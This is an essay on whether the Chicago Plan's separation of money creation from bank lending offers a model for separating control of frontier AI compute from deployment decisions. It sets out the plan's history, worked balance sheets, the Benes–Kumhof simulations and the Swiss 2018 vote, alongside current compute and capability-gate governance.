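# The Chicago Plan as a model for separating control of AI compute from deployment decisions

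## What is being separated, in banking and in AI?

In 1933, during the Great Depression, American economists proposed the Chicago Plan, which would take the creation of money away from banks and leave lending to companies that first raise the funds they lend. Henry Simons of the University of Chicago was its strongest proponent, and Irving Fisher of Yale set out the case for it in 1936. *The Chicago Plan Revisited* (Benes and Kumhof, 2012), an International Monetary Fund working paper, describes the plan's key feature as the separation of the monetary and credit functions of banking. The monetary function is issuing new money, and the credit function is choosing which borrowers receive funds and on what terms.

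An ordinary bank both creates money and decides whom to lend it to. A company that builds AI models can have a similar pair of powers, controlling a large stock of computing hardware and deciding what to use it for. The Chicago Plan would separate the bank's two functions, which suggests an arrangement for AI in which one body controls the supply of computing power for the most capable models and separate companies decide how to use it.

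### How a bank loan creates money

Most money is bank deposits, the balances in people's accounts, rather than notes and coins. In Britain at the end of 2013, deposits made up 97 per cent of the money that households and companies held (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, *Money creation in the modern economy*, Bank of England, 2014). A deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and banks create new deposits mainly by making loans.

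The online textbook chapter CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The financial sector* has a simple example. Alpha Bank agrees to lend $1,000 to Company A, which wants to buy a computer. The bank does not need anyone to have paid in $1,000 beforehand. It adds $1,000 to Company A's account, and its balance sheet grows by two lines:

| Change at Alpha Bank | Assets | Liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to Company A | +$1,000 | |
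| Company A's deposit | | +$1,000 |

The loan is an asset because Company A must repay it, and the deposit is a liability because the bank owes Company A that sum on demand. The two entries cancel, so the bank is no richer, but the economy now contains $1,000 of new spendable money, and nobody else's balance has gone down.

Company A then buys its computer from Company B. If both companies bank with Alpha, the deposit moves from one account to the other. If Company B banks with Beta Bank, Alpha has to pay Beta in reserves, the money that banks hold in accounts at the central bank. Alpha's reserves fall by $1,000 and Beta's rise by $1,000, so total reserves don't change. Total deposits are still $1,000 higher than before the loan. When a borrower pays off a bank loan, the loan and an equal amount of deposits disappear.

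So a single decision by the loan officer at Alpha added $1,000 to the money supply and gave Company A, rather than another applicant, the first use of that money.

Benes and Kumhof attribute the problem to this joint effect. When banks become more willing to lend, credit and money expand together. When banks become fearful, both contract, and households and firms run short of money even though their need for it has not changed. Fisher and many of his contemporaries thought these swings were the major cause of booms and slumps.

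Alpha's lending has limits. Borrowers must want loans at an interest rate that leaves the bank a profit. Regulators require a minimum of shareholders' equity relative to assets, and each new loan lowers that ratio. The bank also needs enough reserves to meet withdrawals and pay other banks. McLeay and colleagues call the central bank's interest rate the ultimate constraint on money creation. But raising that rate makes borrowing more expensive in general while leaving the two functions in the same bank.

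### The reserve ratio and its ceiling

Older textbooks describe a firmer limit. A reserve ratio is the share of its deposits that a bank must hold as reserves, and in the textbook model it puts a ceiling on the whole banking system:

maximum deposits = reserves ÷ reserve ratio

Suppose the reserve ratio is 10 per cent and someone deposits $100 in cash at a bank. The bank keeps $10 and lends $90. The borrower spends the $90, the seller deposits it in a second bank, and that bank keeps $9 and lends $81. As this continues, the sum of the deposits ($100, $90, $81 and so on) approaches $100 ÷ 0.10, or $1,000. Government-issued money backs $100 of that total, and bank lending created the other $900.

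The Chicago Plan called for a reserve ratio of 100 per cent. At that ratio, the first bank must keep the entire $100 and can lend none of it, so total deposits cannot exceed $100 ÷ 1.00, or $100. Customers can still make payments from their accounts, but no bank can increase total deposits by lending.

The ceiling simplifies how banks lend and is a poor guide to present practice. The St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, gives the formula in *Teaching the Linkage Between Banks and the Fed* (2021) mainly to persuade teachers to drop it. Banks decide how much to lend and then obtain the reserves they need, which is the reverse of the textbook order. In normal times the central bank supplies those reserves on demand at a price it sets. Britain has no reserve requirement at all. In the United States the top ratio was 10 per cent until 26 March 2020, when the central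 bank cut every ratio to zero, as the Federal Reserve's *Reserve Requirements* page records. The formula no longer works there because it would mean dividing by zero. Many US banks were avoiding the requirement long before it was cut. From the early 1990s they used software to sweep customers' balances overnight into accounts that it did not cover, and the ratio of deposits to reserves, which should have stayed roughly constant, rose from about 40 to about 80 over that decade.

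McLeay and colleagues call it a misconception that banks merely pass on savers' deposits, but some economists think this correction goes too far. A blog post in reply, *money creation propagating confusion* (2014), defends the intermediary picture as "a very useful way to begin thinking about what a bank does", since a bank does borrow from one set of people and lend to another. Both descriptions fit Alpha Bank once Company A has paid Company B, a seller that also banks there. Company A then owes the bank, and the bank owes Company B. The intermediary picture leaves out that Company B's deposit did not exist until the bank made the loan.

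A 100 per cent reserve ratio caps the quantity of money only if somebody also fixes the quantity of reserves. If the central bank gave reserves to every bank that asked, the banks would still set the money supply through their lending, whatever the ratio.

### Compute, training and weights

Compute is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word for the specialised chips that AI systems need and the software and infrastructure that run them. People also use it for an amount of calculation, as in "the compute that went into a model".

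The models are neural networks, large webs of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the model works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular kinds of work. "Frontier training compute" means the large concentrations of chips needed to train the most capable models.

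Training produces a set of weights, in effect a very large file. Controlling weights is very different from controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that hardware is a physical good, so its owner can count it and keep others from using it. Trained models are much easier to share. Someone who steals a file of weights, or downloads one that a developer has published, can run a copy with far less hardware than it took to train the model.

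### Inference and deployment

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as when a chatbot plans a trip for someone. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but models produce a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged that by 2024 inference already used most of the world's AI compute. Inference also affects what a model can do. "Reasoning" systems work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems by using more compute during inference.

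Deployment means putting a trained model to use. It can be external, for customers who reach the model through an app or a programming interface, or internal, for the developer's own purposes. A company that never releases a model but uses it to write its own software has still deployed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know particularly little about internally deployed systems.

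### Why one company can hold both powers

Large-scale training and large-scale inference both need big clusters of AI chips in data centres, so the owner of a cluster can keep choosing what to run on it. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 suitable chips and has just finished a training run. It can start training a successor, sell the model's output to the public or to a few large clients, or put many copies of the model to work on its own research. Because it owns the hardware, it doesn't need anyone else's agreement to do any of these unless a law or contract requires it.

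One company can control the chips, develop the model and deploy it, or several companies can divide these roles. Some developers train on their own compute, and others rent it from specialised providers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the company that trains a model is generally not the one that serves it to users, but that the providers who allocate clusters for training also handle inference.

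Control of compute and deployment decisions are less tightly connected than money creation and lending are in a bank. Alpha Bank creates money and lends it in a single act. A developer that assigns 10,000 of its chips to a customer's work is using chips it acquired earlier, by a separate decision. The two powers are connected only because they have the same owner, which probably makes them easier to separate in AI than in banking. The looser connection also means that the argument from credit swings does not apply to AI without further support, since a developer's change of mind about its customers does not change the stock of chips.

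### Capability gates

Controlling compute means controlling an input to AI models. Governments can also intervene at the model itself through a capability gate, a decision point at which a model must pass a test of what it can do before its developer may train it further, release it or use it. Existing compute thresholds instead measure what went into a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari found that this threshold, like the comparable American and British ones, imposes no obligations on inference.

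The United States has had a partial example since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Under the procedure described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies run a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release, which goes to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch errors.

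Government review of AI models is voluntary for developers. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as stating that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The framework that the White House completed by early August is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

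Voluntary arrangements can still constrain developers. In late June, before the framework was complete, OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. If that description is accurate, the government did more than operate a gate, where the decision is whether a model is fit for release. Approving customers one at a time is much closer to a bank's choice of borrowers, the kind of choice that the Chicago Plan meant to leave in private hands.

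### The question

If joining two powers caused trouble in banking, does joining control of compute with the choice of its uses cause similar trouble in AI, and would the same remedy help? Economists disagree about how much of the harm in banking came from joining the two powers and how much separating them would cure, so that premise needs checking first. Whether the harm in AI is similar and whether the remedy would work are also separate questions. Joint control of compute might do a different kind of harm from a credit boom, for instance by letting a company deploy a powerful model internally before anyone outside has examined it. Or the harm might be similar and the remedy still fail, because controlling chips does not give a body control over weights that already exist.

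No published work seems to develop the comparison between the Chicago Plan and AI compute. The plan's advocates write about banks, and Kumhof (2026), who presented the case again in Budapest in May under the old title *The Chicago Plan Revisited*, does not mention AI. Writers on compute governance have preferred other comparisons. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to uranium. Ansari draws on finance, but only for transaction monitoring and banks' duty to know their customers, which concern who uses a service rather than who creates money. There is plenty of evidence about banks and about AI, but applying the evidence from one to the other requires inference.

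## How did the Chicago Plan separate money from lending?

The Chicago Plan began as a short memorandum that Frank Knight, an economist at the University of Chicago, sent to about forty people on 16 March 1933. American banks had reopened three days earlier after a nationwide closure. Seven colleagues, including Henry Simons, signed the memorandum with Knight. They hoped to have found a reader "who will not think we are quite looney", according to a typed postscript quoted in Phillips (1992), *The ‘Chicago Plan’ and New Deal Banking Reform*.

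The economists wanted the government to guarantee deposits during the emergency, wind up every existing bank and replace them with two kinds of company, one to hold deposits and one to lend. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, gave the memorandum to President Roosevelt within a week. He told Roosevelt that the plan would be a more decisive break than the founding of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

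Simons wrote a longer version that November and reworked the proposal in a 1934 pamphlet, *A Positive Program for Laissez Faire*, which became a chapter of his *Economic Policy for a Free Society* (1948). Irving Fisher adopted the idea in 1934, published *100% Money* the following year and campaigned for the reform until his death in 1947.

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist with a Nobel Prize, had proposed the idea earlier, in *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926). He wanted banks to hold a pound of national money for every pound in their customers' current accounts, and to lend only money whose owners had agreed to give up its use for a fixed period. Knight reviewed the book in 1927 and praised this proposal, and Benes and Kumhof credit Soddy with the first version of the plan.

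Tavlas (2020) argues in *On the Controversy Over the Origins of the Chicago Plan* that Knight, and probably Simons, had the idea before Soddy's book came out. Knight told Fisher in 1937 that he had taught practically the same doctrine since 1917. Simons told Fisher in 1934 that he had started on it about ten years earlier. Both men were recalling their own work, Knight long afterwards, so their letters are weak evidence of who came first. Simons's letter is more useful for its account of the problem. He started from the English Bank Charter Act of 1844, which dealt with the backing of banknotes but not of deposits, and tried to extend its principle to deposits. He thought the Act would have been an almost perfect solution if banks could have issued money only as notes.

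### Simons's seven measures

In the 1934 pamphlet Simons listed seven measures on money and banking:

1. The federal government takes full ownership of the Federal Reserve banks.
2. Congress annuls all existing bank charters, with perhaps two years' notice, and assigns deposit-taking and lending to different classes of corporation.
3. Every institution that holds deposits or offers chequing accounts, or any substitute for them, keeps reserves of 100 per cent in cash or in deposits at the Federal Reserve.
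4. During a transition period, the Federal Reserve buys investments on a very large scale, so that its own money gradually replaces the money that banks had created.
5. Federal Reserve notes and deposits replace all other currency, including silver dollars, gold coins and the notes of national banks.
6. Congress writes a simple rule of monetary policy into law, and a new National Monetary Authority carries it out.
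7. The Federal Reserve banks no longer have to hold reserves against their own notes and deposits, and the Authority receives broad administrative powers.

The plan had to require full reserves, as well as split the charters, to stop private companies from creating money. Without full reserves, a deposit company that never made a loan could still buy a bond and pay for it by adding to the seller's account, just as Alpha Bank created a deposit for Company A.

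The Federal Reserve would have needed to make large purchases during the transition because imposing full reserves overnight would have destroyed most of the money supply. In the textbook case, where banks hold $100 in reserves against $1,000 in deposits, deposits would have had to shrink to $100. Under Simons's plan, the Federal Reserve would instead buy $900 of investments from the banks with newly created reserves, raising reserves to $1,000 and leaving deposits unchanged. Simons expected the Federal Reserve to end up with a substantial part of the federal debt, perhaps most of it, which would relieve taxpayers of that much of the burden.

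### A warehouse for money and a trust for lending

Simons's new deposit banks would "accept deposits just as warehouses accept goods". They would keep customers' money, transfer it when a customer wrote a cheque, and charge a fee. Because they would make no loans, depositors could not lose money when a borrower defaulted. Under the November memorandum, the government would provide such accounts through the postal savings system if private companies failed to offer them.

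Investment trusts, which are companies that pool their shareholders' money and invest it, would take over lending. In the pamphlet, a trust gets its funds by selling its own stock and can lend only what the sales raise. To see how this differs from Alpha Bank in the accounts, suppose Company A again wants to borrow $1,000, and the only money in this small economy is $1,000 that a saver keeps at a deposit bank.

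| | Saver's deposit | Trust's deposit | Company A's deposit | Total deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Saver buys shares in the trust | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Trust lends to Company A | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Unlike Alpha's loan, the trust's loan leaves total deposits unchanged, because Company A receives only what the saver gave up. Repayment doesn't destroy money either, since the $1,000 moves back into the trust's account, where it can be lent again.

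Credit could still rise and fall under this arrangement. Savers might rush to buy trust shares one year and refuse them the next, and a trust might hold on to its cash. In the theory behind the November memorandum, as Tavlas describes it, business cycles start with changes in how quickly people spend their money, and bank lending then makes the swings much worse. The two new institutions would stop bank lending from amplifying the swings but would not prevent the initial changes in spending.

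### Why the lender's money comes from shareholders

If Company A fails and repays only $700, the trust loses $300, and its shareholders bear that loss because their shares are worth less. The trust owes them no fixed sum, so it has not defaulted. Money in the deposit banks is unaffected.

Shareholders also cannot ask the trust for their money back. A shareholder who wants cash has to sell the shares to somebody else. The price may drop sharply, but the trust keeps its funds and Company A keeps its loan. At an ordinary bank, depositors can demand their balances today even though borrowers may not have to repay for years. Simons thought the financial system depended on the illusion that the same funds could be "both available and invested". If many depositors demand their money at once, the bank has to call in loans or refuse to renew them, and its borrowers must then sell goods or equipment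 in a hurry to raise cash.

Simons therefore cared about how people turn their claims into money. They can cash some claims by demanding payment from the debtor or refusing to renew a loan when it falls due, but can cash others only by selling them to a third party. A three-month business loan is almost as dangerous as a deposit by this test, while a long-term bond is much less so. Simons would have liked all investment to be equity, but as a practical step he suggested that corporations limit their fixed debts to perhaps 20 per cent of their assets.

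His wording was looser in the November 1933 memorandum, in which the trusts would raise money by selling their own "securities", a term that covers bonds as well as shares. Benes and Kumhof read the original plan as allowing both. The pamphlet contains the strict version, in which lenders raise money only by selling stock.

### Investors without votes

Whoever supplies a company's capital may end up running it. Simons addressed this danger in the pamphlet's proposals against monopoly, which are separate from its banking measures. He would have allowed only a special class of investment corporations to own shares in other companies, and the shares they held would carry no votes. The law would forbid these corporations to influence management, and their officers could not also be officers of an operating company.

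The Federal Trade Commission, the competition regulator, would also administer caps on an investment corporation's total property, its percentage holding in any one company and its total investment in any one industry. Simons wanted these corporations to be "merely passive investors" that spread their shareholders' risk across many companies.

The pamphlet doesn't make clear whether Simons meant these limits to cover the lending trusts. A ban on voting would make little difference to a lender, because loans carry no votes. But Simons used the term "investment trust" for both roles. By 1946, according to Benes and Kumhof, he wanted corporate debt to disappear, which would leave the trusts investing in shares. The limits on voting and influence would then apply to them directly. A trust could decide which companies received capital and on what terms, and it could refuse to invest in them again,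 but it could not tell them how to operate.

### The version that kept the banks

Only some supporters of 100 per cent reserves wanted new lending companies. Tavlas notes that Fisher never endorsed replacing the lending banks with investment trusts. Demeulemeester's *The 100% money proposal and its implications for banking* distinguishes a "Currie–Fisher" approach, which would preserve banking, from the Chicago approach, which would abolish it. It traces the split partly to different definitions of money.

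Lauchlin Currie, an economist working for the US Treasury, submitted his version in September 1934. It set a reserve ratio of 100 per cent for accounts on which customers could write cheques and zero for other accounts. Phillips illustrates the change with a bank that starts with a 15 per cent reserve ratio:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 15 | 100 |
| Loans | 85 | 85 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **185** |
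| Chequing deposits | 100 | 100 |
| Interest-free note owed to the Federal Reserve | 0 | 85 |
| **Total liabilities** | **100** | **185** |

The bank gets its extra 85 of reserves by giving the Federal Reserve a note that bears no interest and may never fall due. It keeps all its loans and income. Currie also protected the bank's future income. If chequing deposits later rose by 10, the bank would have to hold the whole 10 as reserves, but the Federal Reserve would pay it interest on 8.5 of that, the amount it could have lent under the old ratio.

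Under Currie's version, a bank can no longer create money by lending, but it still runs the payment system and chooses borrowers. Simons would have divided those jobs between separate companies. Both versions set the same limit on chequing money, so separate companies are not strictly necessary to control its quantity. Separation would also mean that the company storing money has no borrowers to favour and that the government has no chequing accounts to protect at the company that lends.

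### Three ways of funding credit

Once lenders cannot create deposits, they need another source of money to lend. Benes and Kumhof found three arrangements in the literature of the 1930s and 1940s. In the first, the strict version of Simons's trust, lenders raise money only by issuing equity. In the second, a trust also borrows from savers by issuing debt that people cannot use as money. The third combines equity with treasury credit, which means government loans to private lenders.

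| Source of funds | What the lender owes | Can the funder demand early repayment? | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | No fixed sum | No, but shares can be sold | Prevents fraud and preserves competition |
| Non-monetary debt | A fixed sum on an agreed date | No, but the funder can refuse to renew | Also regulates the debt so that it does not become a near-money |
| Treasury credit | A loan from the government | The government decides the terms | Supplies the funds and sets the interest rate |

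In their own version, Benes and Kumhof use treasury credit and no private debt funding. One reason is to keep near-monies from developing. Another is that banks can replace their deposit funding at once by borrowing from the government, even when deposits far exceed the stock of government bonds available to back them. James Angell, an economist who made a similar proposal in 1935, had worried about this shortage of bonds.

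Banks pay little for deposits because people accept little or no interest in return for money they can spend at any time. A trust that had to attract investors would pay more and would charge its borrowers more. The government could lend to the trust at a lower rate than investors would, and the interest it collected would help it cut taxes.

None of these advantages is needed to stop lenders from creating money, since funding them with equity also prevents it. Under Simons's arrangement, savers finance borrowers through a trust. Treasury credit changes this by having the government finance the lenders, so savers take part only as the lenders' shareholders.

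### The plan on a balance sheet

Benes and Kumhof show what the treasury-credit version would do to the whole US financial system. Their figures are rounded percentages of a year's gross domestic product (GDP). Before the plan takes effect, banks hold 20 in government bonds, 80 in investment loans and 100 in other loans, such as mortgages, consumer loans and short-term loans to businesses. They fund these assets with 184 in deposits and 16 in shareholders' equity. "Deposits" here means all the banks' debts, including near-monies, so the figure is much larger than the total in chequing accounts.

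| Per cent of GDP | Start | Banks borrow reserves | 120 of loans and bonds cancelled | Equity reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 0 | 184 | 184 | 184 |
| Government bonds | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Investment loans | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Other loans | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total assets** | **200** | **384** | **264** | **264** |
| Deposits | 184 | 184 | 184 | 184 |
| Treasury credit | 0 | 184 | 64 | 71 |
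| Equity | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| **Total liabilities** | **200** | **384** | **264** | **264** |

First, the banks borrow 184 from the treasury and hold it as reserves, so every deposit is now fully backed. This nearly doubles the banks' balance sheet, but depositors have the same amount of money as before.

Next, the government uses 120 of the 184 in treasury credit that the banks owe it to cancel debts. It offsets 20 against the government bonds the banks hold. To cancel the 100 in private loans, it gives citizens and firms balances that they can use only to repay bank loans. As they repay, the loans disappear and the banks' debt to the treasury falls by the same amount. Treasury credit drops to 64.

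Finally, the banks have fewer risky assets, so they need less equity to absorb losses. They pay 7 to their shareholders, and the government taxes the payment away and lends the 7 back to the banks. Equity falls from 16 to 9, and treasury credit rises from 64 to 71.

The final balance sheet has two separate parts. On the money side, reserves of 184 back deposits of 184. On the credit side, treasury credit of 71 and equity of 9 fund investment loans of 80. A bad investment loan can cause losses for the shareholders or the treasury, but not for depositors.

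Hampl's lecture *Potential reforms I*, based on Kumhof's slides, goes through the same steps but splits the banks into "money banks" and "credit investment trusts" before any debts are cancelled. This is closer to Simons's proposal for different classes of corporation. The 2012 paper instead separates money from lending by drawing a line across the banks' combined balance sheet.

The government starts with debt of 80. Cancelling the bonds held by banks reduces this to 60, and the banks now owe the government 71, so it becomes a net creditor by 11. That result depends on not counting the 184 in newly issued reserves as government debt. Benes and Kumhof classify the reserves as government equity, arguing that nobody can make the government redeem its money for anything else.

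The private buy-back also depends on the model's assumption that everyone within a given group of borrowers owes the same amount, so that equal payments clear every debt exactly. Real households owe very different amounts, so equal payments would leave some still in debt and give others a spare financial asset. Benes and Kumhof would bring back investment trusts to channel money from the households with spare assets to those still in debt.

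The government also does not have to remain the main source of funds for credit. Hampl includes an optional last step in which the treasury uses 60 of its credit to repay the government debt held outside the banks. The trusts then fund their 80 in loans with 60 in long-term private deposits that cannot serve as money, 11 in treasury credit and 9 in equity. The drawback is the loss of government bonds, which investors use as a safe form of saving and as a benchmark for other interest rates. Simons's strict version would require shareholders to provide all 80, five times the banks' initial equity.

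### Who chooses the borrowers?

Simons wanted the government to control the quantity of money partly to keep the state out of lending. He insisted that his measures had "no affinity whatever" with nationalising the banks. He argued that the existing banking system was exposed to a government takeover because it was so unstable. If lending were separate from deposits, the state could limit itself to preventing fraud and keeping the investment markets competitive.

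Simons returned to the point in a 1936 article, *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy*, also reprinted in *Economic Policy for a Free Society*. Some of his contemporaries favoured "qualitative" control of credit, in which officials encourage lending for some purposes and discourage it for others. Simons replied that this amounted to "political control over the direction of private investment", and that the authorities should control only the total quantity of money. He would have kept Congress, the Treasury and the monetary authority out of the choice of investments. He would also have excluded any organisation of bankers, because he wanted lenders to compete.

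The plan's main sponsor in Congress, Bronson Cutting, wanted the government to control credit as well as money. Cutting, a progressive Republican senator from New Mexico, received an outline from Simons in March 1934, and the newspaper writer Robert Hemphill turned the proposal into a bill. It required reserves of 100 per cent against demand deposits and 5 per cent against savings deposits, and it created a Federal Monetary Authority to control the currency. None of the main provisions Phillips lists has officials choosing borrowers. But a few weeks before introducing the bill, Cutting said in a speech that "issuing of credit should be exclusively a government function", and Phillips concludes that the bill was meant to bring both the money supply and the availability of credit under government control. The same reserve requirement could therefore appeal both to someone who wanted to protect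 private lending and to someone who wanted to end it.

Cutting did not expect his bill to pass, and it never became law. Congress passed the Banking Act of 1935 instead, and banks went on creating deposits by lending.

Treasury credit again raises the question of whether the government would control lending, since it would be the lenders' largest creditor. In his 2026 presentation, Kumhof says the government would control neither the quantity of credit nor its allocation. It could affect only the price, by setting the interest rate on treasury credit and raising it when lending grew too fast. The 2012 paper gave the government more power by including a rule on bank capital meant to control the quantity of lending. Neither version has officials approve individual loans. However, the 2012 simulation can't show much about private choice between different kinds of borrowing, because the government's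 buy-back has already removed the mortgages, consumer loans and short-term business loans.

A government that supplies 71 of every 80 lent could also attach conditions later, for example by charging less for loans to a favoured industry. A law could forbid this, but the government would still have the means to do it. In Simons's equity-only version, the government lends nothing to the trusts, so it would have no loan terms to change.

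## Has the separation been shown to work in banking?

Irving Fisher made four claims for the Chicago Plan in 1936, which Benes and Kumhof summarise as follows:

1. Governments could control swings in credit and bank-created money much better.
2. Bank runs would end.
3. Government debt, net of what banks owe the government, would fall dramatically.
4. Private debt could fall too, because creating money would no longer require somebody to borrow.

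Benes and Kumhof tested these claims in a simulated US economy. Their dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model is a set of equations for how households, firms, banks and the government respond to one another and to unexpected shocks. They fitted it to US data, mostly from 1990 to 2006, then changed the banking rules and calculated where the economy would settle.

"The Chicago Plan Revisited" reports support for all four of Fisher's claims, but the last three follow almost directly from its version of the reform, in which the government becomes the lenders' only creditor and pays off most private debt. The simulation was a more serious test of the first claim and of a claim not on Fisher's list, that the economy would produce more.

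### Where the output gain comes from

In the 2012 model, GDP eventually rises by almost 10 per cent. Investment rises by 27 per cent and consumption by almost 5 per cent, although consumption drops for the first few years. The gain has three sources:

| Change | Before | After | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate on government bonds | 3% | 1.07% | Investors accept lower rates when net government debt falls |
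| Yearly revenue from issuing money | None | 3.6% of GDP | People hold government money worth about 180% of GDP at zero interest |
| Cost of monitoring loans | 2.0% of GDP | 0.7% of GDP | The cancelled loans served only to create money |

The first two figures are easy to reproduce. In the model, the real interest rate falls by 0.03 percentage points for each percentage point fall in the ratio of government debt to GDP. If half of treasury credit counts as an offset, net government debt falls from 80 to 16 per cent of GDP, so the interest rate falls by 64 × 0.03 = 1.92 points. The revenue comes from economic growth. A money stock of 180 per cent of GDP that grows by 2 per cent a year gives the government new money worth 3.6 per cent of GDP. In the simulation, the government uses this money to cut taxes, including a cut of almost 5 percentage points in the tax rate on wages.

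Both results depend on how much money the government takes over. Benes and Kumhof include the liabilities of lenders outside the regulated banks, because investors use many of these liabilities much like money. M3, a broad measure of the US money supply, was about 80 per cent of GDP in 2006. If the government replaced only that amount, it would gain 1.6 per cent of GDP a year by the same arithmetic.

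The assumption about cancelled loans is harder to accept. In the model, mortgages, consumer loans and short-term business loans exist only so that banks can create enough money, and the economy loses nothing useful when they disappear. Real households also take out mortgages to buy a house before they have saved its price, and the next generation of buyers would want to do the same.

The 10 per cent estimate therefore covers a package of policies, and separating money from lending is only one of them. The government also cancels debts, cuts taxes and lends to banks below its own borrowing rate, which costs it 1.3 per cent of GDP a year.

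Kumhof's revised 2024 paper estimates the output gain at nearly 17 per cent. In the version he presented in 2026, private debt falls from 150 to 50 per cent of GDP and net public debt from 75 to 27 per cent. He again attributes growth to lower interest rates and lower taxes, but the third source is now more plentiful money instead of lower monitoring costs. In this version, the government pays interest on its money, so people give up less by holding it. The larger estimate comes from a revision of the same model, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one. The increase from 10 to 17 per cent also suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on modelling choices.

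### Separation alone did not calm the cycle

To test Fisher's first claim, Benes and Kumhof simulated a credit boom in which banks grow steadily more confident in their borrowers for three years, then suddenly lose that confidence. Under the present system, GDP rises by just under 2 per cent and then falls by more than 5 per cent.

Under the Chicago Plan, money and credit move independently, as Fisher wanted. But when the government adjusts only the interest rate on treasury credit, GDP swings almost as much as before, and investment swings more. GDP swings shrink by about half only when the government also raises banks' capital requirements during the boom, which pushes their ratio of equity to risk-weighted assets from 10.5 to 15 per cent.

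The comparison favours the plan because the simulated present system has a fixed capital requirement. Benes and Kumhof argue that a variable requirement would be less effective in the present system, since one bank can create the money that a customer uses to buy shares in another. That may be true, but they did not simulate the present system with a variable requirement, so their results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the separation.

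Kumhof's 2026 version makes the cycle milder by sharply raising the rate on treasury credit when lending is high, whereas the 2012 rule responded to inflation. In both versions, the government needs to control the money supply and also have a tool that acts on lending. Under a compute version of the plan, a body that controlled only the total supply might similarly do little to stop a rush into one risky use.

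A simulation also can't show how people would respond to a system that nobody has lived under. The banks in the model do not look for substitutes for government money, and the government keeps to its own rules. Even then, when Benes and Kumhof lowered the treasury credit rate quickly, investment demand surged and destabilised the rest of the simulated economy, so they made the rate fall slowly. A real treasury would have to find a safe speed without being able to rerun the economy.

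### Why the 1930s reforms stopped short

Congress found a less drastic way to stop bank runs. The Banking Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance, which began in January 1934 and at first covered up to $2,500 per depositor. About 4,000 banks failed or suspended business in 1933, while nine insured banks failed in 1934.

Deposit insurance gave small depositors much of the safety that Fisher had promised, while banks kept their power to create money. Blockworks' *The Chicago Plan Comeback*, a recent newsletter article, suggests that rebuilding the banking system may therefore have looked like an unnecessary risk. The timing fits this explanation, but opposition from bankers or doubts about the plan itself could also have mattered.

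Between August 1936 and May 1937, the Federal Reserve doubled the required reserve ratios, which reached 26 per cent for demand deposits at the largest city banks. A severe recession followed. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later gave the higher requirements much of the blame, while other economists have argued that most banks already had enough spare reserves to meet them. Either way, the increase was a poor test of the Chicago Plan, under which the Federal Reserve would have supplied the extra reserves by buying investments from the banks.

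### Switzerland's vote in 2018

In Switzerland, campaigners for "sovereign money", a proposal closely related to the Chicago Plan, collected more than 110,000 valid signatures for a constitutional amendment to stop banks from creating money that customers can spend on demand. On 10 June 2018, 75.7 per cent of voters rejected the amendment, on a turnout of 33.8 per cent. Assenmacher and Brand (2018), in *The Swiss Sovereign Money Initiative*, report that every canton voted against it. Support was highest in Geneva, at 40.3 per cent.

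The amendment would have moved sight deposits, the balances that customers can spend on demand, off the banks' balance sheets and made them direct claims on the Swiss National Bank. The central bank would have lent commercial banks the money to replace this funding, which they would have repaid over 10 to 20 years. The central bank would also have given newly created money to the federal government, the cantons or citizens without receiving an asset in return. Simons and Fisher had not proposed this last measure, and several of the objections concerned it.

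The critics' best argument was that the reform would not have addressed the source of the 2008 crisis. In 2007, Swiss residents' sight deposits in francs made up only about 7 per cent of the banks' liabilities and capital (CHF 232 billion of CHF 3,488 billion). The large Swiss banks got into trouble because they had invested in American mortgage securities and could not renew their dollar funding. Assenmacher and Brand conclude that safe franc accounts would have protected domestic payments but would not have changed the course of the crisis. They also argue, as does Bacchetta (2018) in *The sovereign money initiative in Switzerland*, that a perfectly safe account could make runs worse by giving frightened savers somewhere to move their savings deposits.

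Bacchetta also disputes the link between money and credit. From 1985 to 2015, monthly changes in Swiss bank credit had almost no correlation (−0.05) with changes in M1 (cash plus sight deposits). M1 fell during the credit boom of the early 1990s. This is good evidence that controlling sight deposits would not control lending, but weaker evidence against the 2012 model, which also puts near-monies under the reserve rule.

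Bacchetta estimated the cost of full reserves with data from 1993 to 2006, when interest rates were positive. The state would have gained 0.7 per cent of GDP a year. Depositors would have lost 1 per cent, because their accounts would no longer pay interest, and banks would have lost about 0.15 per cent. The net loss would have been roughly 0.4 per cent, compared with the gain of nearly 10 per cent in the simulated US economy.

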